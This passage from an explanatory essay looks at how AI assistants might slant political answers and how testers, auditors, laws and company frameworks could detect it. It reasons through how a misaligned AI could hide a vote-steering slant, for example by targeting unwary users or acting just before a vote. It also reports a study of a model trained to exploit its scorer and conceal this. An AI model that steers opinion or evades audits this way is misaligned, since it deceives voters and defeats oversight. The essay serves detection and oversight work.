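Outsiders can still test the assistant by asking it questions. *IssueBench* (2025) provides 2,490,576 test prompts, which combine 3,916 templates for writing requests with 212 political issues, each framed in three ways. Both the templates and the issues come from real conversations. The prompts could be used to measure, for example, whether a model tends to write negatively about AI regulation, which could turn users and eventually society against regulation.

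This method works for a bias that appears in the answers every user gets. It could miss a bias that depends on the user, because the prompts pair an issue with a request and leave out users' stored history. The model that learned to encourage gullible users passed standard tests for much the same reason.

Testers need to invent users to find a slant that depends on the user. They could open three accounts, complain about paperwork in one, mention hospital shifts in another and express worry about surveillance in the third. Once the assistant had memories of each user, the testers would ask it the same question about the law many times from each account, using new chats. Changing one detail at a time would show which details affected the answers.

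But these comparisons wouldn't reveal a slant that every account received equally. To detect that, testers need some idea of a fair answer, and people disagree about what is fair. Testers can partly get around this by also asking about the opposite proposal. If an assistant emphasises the drawbacks of a law that introduces inspections because it is cautious about new legislation, it should also emphasise the drawbacks of a law that abolishes them. If it praises the second law, caution probably isn't the only reason for its first answer.

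If testers invent a user, a capable model might detect this from the user's history, which would probably be short and oddly consistent, and answer fairly. Real users could help by donating their histories, as ChatGPT users did for Zaman and Garimella, but they would give up some privacy. Testers who finished in the summer would also miss a slant that began a week before an autumn vote.

### How much evidence it takes

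Suppose researchers want to know whether an assistant has moved opinion on the inspection law by 1 point on a 100-point scale. They randomly assign some people to ask this assistant about the law and others to ask a fair one, then compare the two groups' average opinions. People's opinions vary widely, with a standard deviation of 25 points. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the usual 5% significance level. The number of people they need in each group is

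2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 1² ≈ 9,800

where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. A shift half as large would take four times as many people, or about 39,000 in each group.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) planned their experiment in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* to detect a 3-point difference, which they calculated would take about 500 people per group. They asked for each person's opinion before and after reading a message, which reduced the influence of long-standing differences between people. Their results imply that individual changes in opinion had a standard deviation of about 16 points. With that much variation, detecting a 1-point shift would still take about 4,200 people per group.

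The effect would be harder to detect in a survey of ordinary users. People choose their own assistants, so the users of one may have differed from everyone else before they asked it anything. Most users also won't have asked about the law. If one in ten did and those people moved by 1 point, the average user would have moved by 0.1, and the formula gives a required sample of nearly a million people per group.

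Checking an assistant's answers for steering is easier than measuring their effect on users' opinions. If an assistant steers the user in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, a random sample of 3,000 conversations has about a 95% chance of including at least one example, since the chance of including none is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%.

Testers must also recognise manipulation when they see it. If it occurs in one conversation in 1,000, a tester who spots only one example in ten would need about 30,000 conversations to find three. A tester who spots every example but wrongly flags 1% of fair answers would expect 30 false alarms and three real cases in 3,000 conversations. Both kinds of error are likely, because a one-sided answer can look like an ordinary choice of what to mention.

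A slant is much easier to detect if the tester knows which topic to ask about. If the assistant slants every answer about the inspection law, and the law comes up in 1 of 1,000 conversations, a tester who reads conversations at random will need about 1,000 on average to find a slanted answer, while one who asks about the law will get one the first time. A weaker slant takes more questions to detect. If a fair model would open with a drawback half the time and this one does so 60% of the time, about 200 answers give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it does so 51% of the time, the tester needs nearly 20,000 answers for the same chance.

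### Steering widely or staying hidden

An AI that wants to change the result of a referendum has to influence many people, and each of them might notice. Suppose each slanted answer has a one-in-a-million chance of leading somebody to recognise the slant and publish convincing evidence. Ten thousand slanted answers would then carry a 1% risk of exposure. Two million, the number in the high estimate for an electorate of 10 million, would carry a risk of about 86%. The one-in-a-million figure is a guess, but with any realistic figure the risk grows with the number of people the AI tries to influence.

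The AI could make its slant milder, but that would also make it less effective. In the experiment with e-books, telling the chatbot to hide its purpose roughly halved the detection score, but also reduced its advantage over the search page from about 39 extra sponsored choices per 100 people to 18. With or without that instruction, the chatbot gained about two extra sponsored choices for each time someone caught it.

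The AI could also target only people who seem unlikely to check, or wait until the last few days before a vote, when investigators would have little time. Either tactic would reduce the number of votes it could change. But it might need only a handful of slanted answers to influence a few officials drafting a law, so the risk of exposure protects a committee much less than a referendum.

A slant that arose by accident appears in tests as well as in ordinary use, so someone who looks for it should find it more easily than a deliberate one. But people may dismiss it as just the way chatbots write.

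A crude slant can be obvious within hours. For a few hours on 14 May 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot, brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations on X. When a baseball podcast asked it for a player's statistics, Grok gave them and then discussed attacks on white farmers (404 Media, *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?*, 2025). xAI said someone had changed Grok's standing instructions without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, to make it give a particular response on a political topic.

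People noticed quickly because Grok replied in public and brought up attacks in South Africa with users who had asked about something else. An instruction to emphasise the attacks only in private chats, and only when someone asked about South Africa, might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

xAI reversed the change. It said that whoever made it had got round the company's process for reviewing such changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), and promised more checks. This was at least the second such failure, since xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, as The Decoder (2025) reports.

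xAI also began publishing Grok's standing instructions so that the public could review each change, according to IT-Online. Anyone who can read an instruction can test the model with and without it, as Tsirtsis and colleagues did with Grok's instruction to challenge "mainstream narratives". Publication makes it harder for a company or a rogue employee to slant an assistant this way, as long as the published version matches the one in use. It reveals nothing about an aim in the weights.

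### Auditing a model for hidden aims

An auditor who wants to find such an aim can question the model, study its training data, or examine its internal activity while it answers. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested these methods in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers and to conceal that it did so, then asked four teams who didn't know the aim to find it. Three teams found it, but the fourth, which could talk to the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not.

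That result is encouraging for developers and the auditors they give access to, but less so for outsiders. The auditors also knew there was something to find. An aim that affected only answers about one law, and only shortly before a vote, might be harder to discover.

In *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, Rushing suggests other ways to expose deception. Developers could ask models to confess when they are trying to mislead someone, or offer them something in return for reporting their own lies. Rushing is sceptical about simply training the models to be truthful. If training has already produced an AI that tries to deceive people, there is no clear reason to expect more training to make it stop.

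Audits like these are designed to detect deliberate steering. If a model has only absorbed a bias against regulation, there is no hidden intent to uncover, and testers would do better to measure the slant in its answers.

### Limits on memory, second opinions and labels

Limiting an assistant's memory would hardly weaken its arguments, but the assistant would find it harder to single out gullible users or remind only one side to vote. The limit would also make the assistant easier to test. If the assistant knew nothing about its users, a tester with a new account would get the same kind of answer as the nurse.

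New York has passed a law that, from January 2027, bars chatbots from using what a minor told them in an earlier session about their health or other personal matters, according to The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children*. The law's definition of an AI companion seems broad enough to cover general assistants. But this restriction doesn't protect adults, who make up nearly all voters.

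Rushing also recommends that governments avoid large memory banks shared by many copies of an AI. This would make it harder for copies to coordinate a plot against a particular official, but they could still follow an aim they already share through their weights.

Another safeguard is to ask an independent model the same question. This should work better against a deliberate slant than against drift, since rival models often share ordinary biases. Rushing hopes people can design debates between rival AIs, judged by a human, for anyone who lacks the time to compare long answers. He warns that this isn't foolproof and that people may not bother.

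Users can also change how they ask. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested twelve models that favoured sponsored products. A short user instruction of about thirty words or parts of words stopped all twelve from favouring them, except when the sponsored products were harmful. Such an instruction can counteract one from a sponsor, but it might not work on a model with its own aim. If the nurse asked for a table of arguments for and against the inspection law, the assistant could still leave out the dangerous product that a similar law had caught.

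Labelling a message as AI-generated seems to make little difference to how persuasive it is. Gallegos and colleagues had 1,601 Americans read messages by GPT-4o in favour of unfamiliar policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI had written the message, some that a human expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author. Support for the policies rose by almost 10 points on average. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it, but it changed the increase in support by only 0.1 points compared with no label, with a plausible range from about 1.7 points lower to 2 points higher.

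Other experiments have had different results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, cites one in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when the label named an AI instead of a human. But this kind of label is mainly useful for posts and articles by unknown authors. The nurse already knows that the assistant is an AI and needs to know whether its answer is slanted. A company would have to find the slant before it could label it, whereas it already knows which content is advertising because somebody paid for it.

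### Laws against manipulation

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative AI. Article 5, as quoted by Inside Privacy, covers subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques that have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if that behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. It has been in force since 2 February 2025, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*, and the European Commission has published non-binding guidelines on it.

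The ban can apply even if nobody intended to manipulate anyone, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, so it could cover some kinds of drift as well as deliberate steering. A regulator would still have to show that an answer made up of true statements was manipulative, that it materially changed what people did, and that the harm was significant. Showing a change in behaviour could require experiments as large as those described above. The law doesn't make a slant easier to find, though it gives a company a reason to correct one that somebody has found.

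The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to look for problems earlier. Its safety chapter requires providers to always assess four risks, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The chapter covers only the most advanced models, and the code is voluntary, as the chairs who led the drafting explain on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Companies can use the code to show that they comply with obligations in the AI Act.

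American states have focused on children and dependence. New York's law bans chatbots from flattering minors or encouraging them to keep secrets. The state's attorney general can sue a developer, and a court could shut the chatbot down, according to the Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026). Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told the AP that several of the law's categories are broad or undefined. That could make it hard to distinguish ordinary responsiveness from banned behavior.

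California passed a law in September 2026 that requires chatbot developers to assess risks to children and undergo an independent audit. A Washington State law from March targets "manipulative engagement techniques" and lets people sue over violations (Loring, 2026, *Does Your Chatbot Have Trust Issues?*). These laws may reduce the commercial pressure on developers to make users attached to their chatbots, but they would do little about a friendly, restrained assistant that gave adults one-sided political answers.

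### What companies test for

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes a threshold for manipulation, which it calls exploratory. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, in ways likely to cause additional severe harm on a large scale. The framework treats manipulation as something people might misuse a model to do. It recommends only moderate security for models that reach the threshold, partly because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself.

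The company based its tests on nine studies with more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India (King, 2026, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*). The AI tried to influence choices such as how to invest or which food supplements to take. Researchers measured whether it succeeded and how often it used manipulative tactics, with and without instructions to do so. It used them most when told to.

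The most relevant tests for an assistant nobody has told to manipulate are those that don't instruct the model to do so. However, success on one subject didn't predict success on another, so a model that is bad at selling supplements could still be good at turning people against a law. A slant of a point or two might also be too small to count as a substantial change in beliefs, even if it reached millions of voters.

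Another part of the framework is more relevant to a misaligned AI. It sets a threshold at which a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Such a model gets regular assessments of misalignment risk, and possible safeguards include monitoring and audits. This addresses deliberate deception in general, but the framework doesn't describe a test for slanted political answers.

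OpenAI used to track persuasion as one of its most serious risks. The blogger thezvi recalls in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the highest threshold was a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. A model could fall far short of that and still change enough minds to decide a close vote.

In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risk categories it tracks. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) restricts tracking to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Gradual steering isn't instantaneous, and its effects are hard to measure. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in Fortune that the company would no longer assess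 models for this risk before release. Thezvi found OpenAI's reasons unconvincing and cites a recommendation from o3, one of the company's own models, to restore persuasion at least as a subject for research.

Harmful manipulation has since returned to OpenAI's official list of risks. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet European and Californian rules, includes it alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. But OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory. It has set severity levels for the other three risks but not for this one, which it thinks it can often address better by monitoring models after release than by testing them beforehand.

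The examples it gives are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. Monitoring can catch customers who use ChatGPT for these, as OpenAI's reports on Russian and Iranian operators show. If the model itself were slanting its answers against the inspection law, there would be no customer to catch, and OpenAI would have to look for the slant in ChatGPT's ordinary answers.
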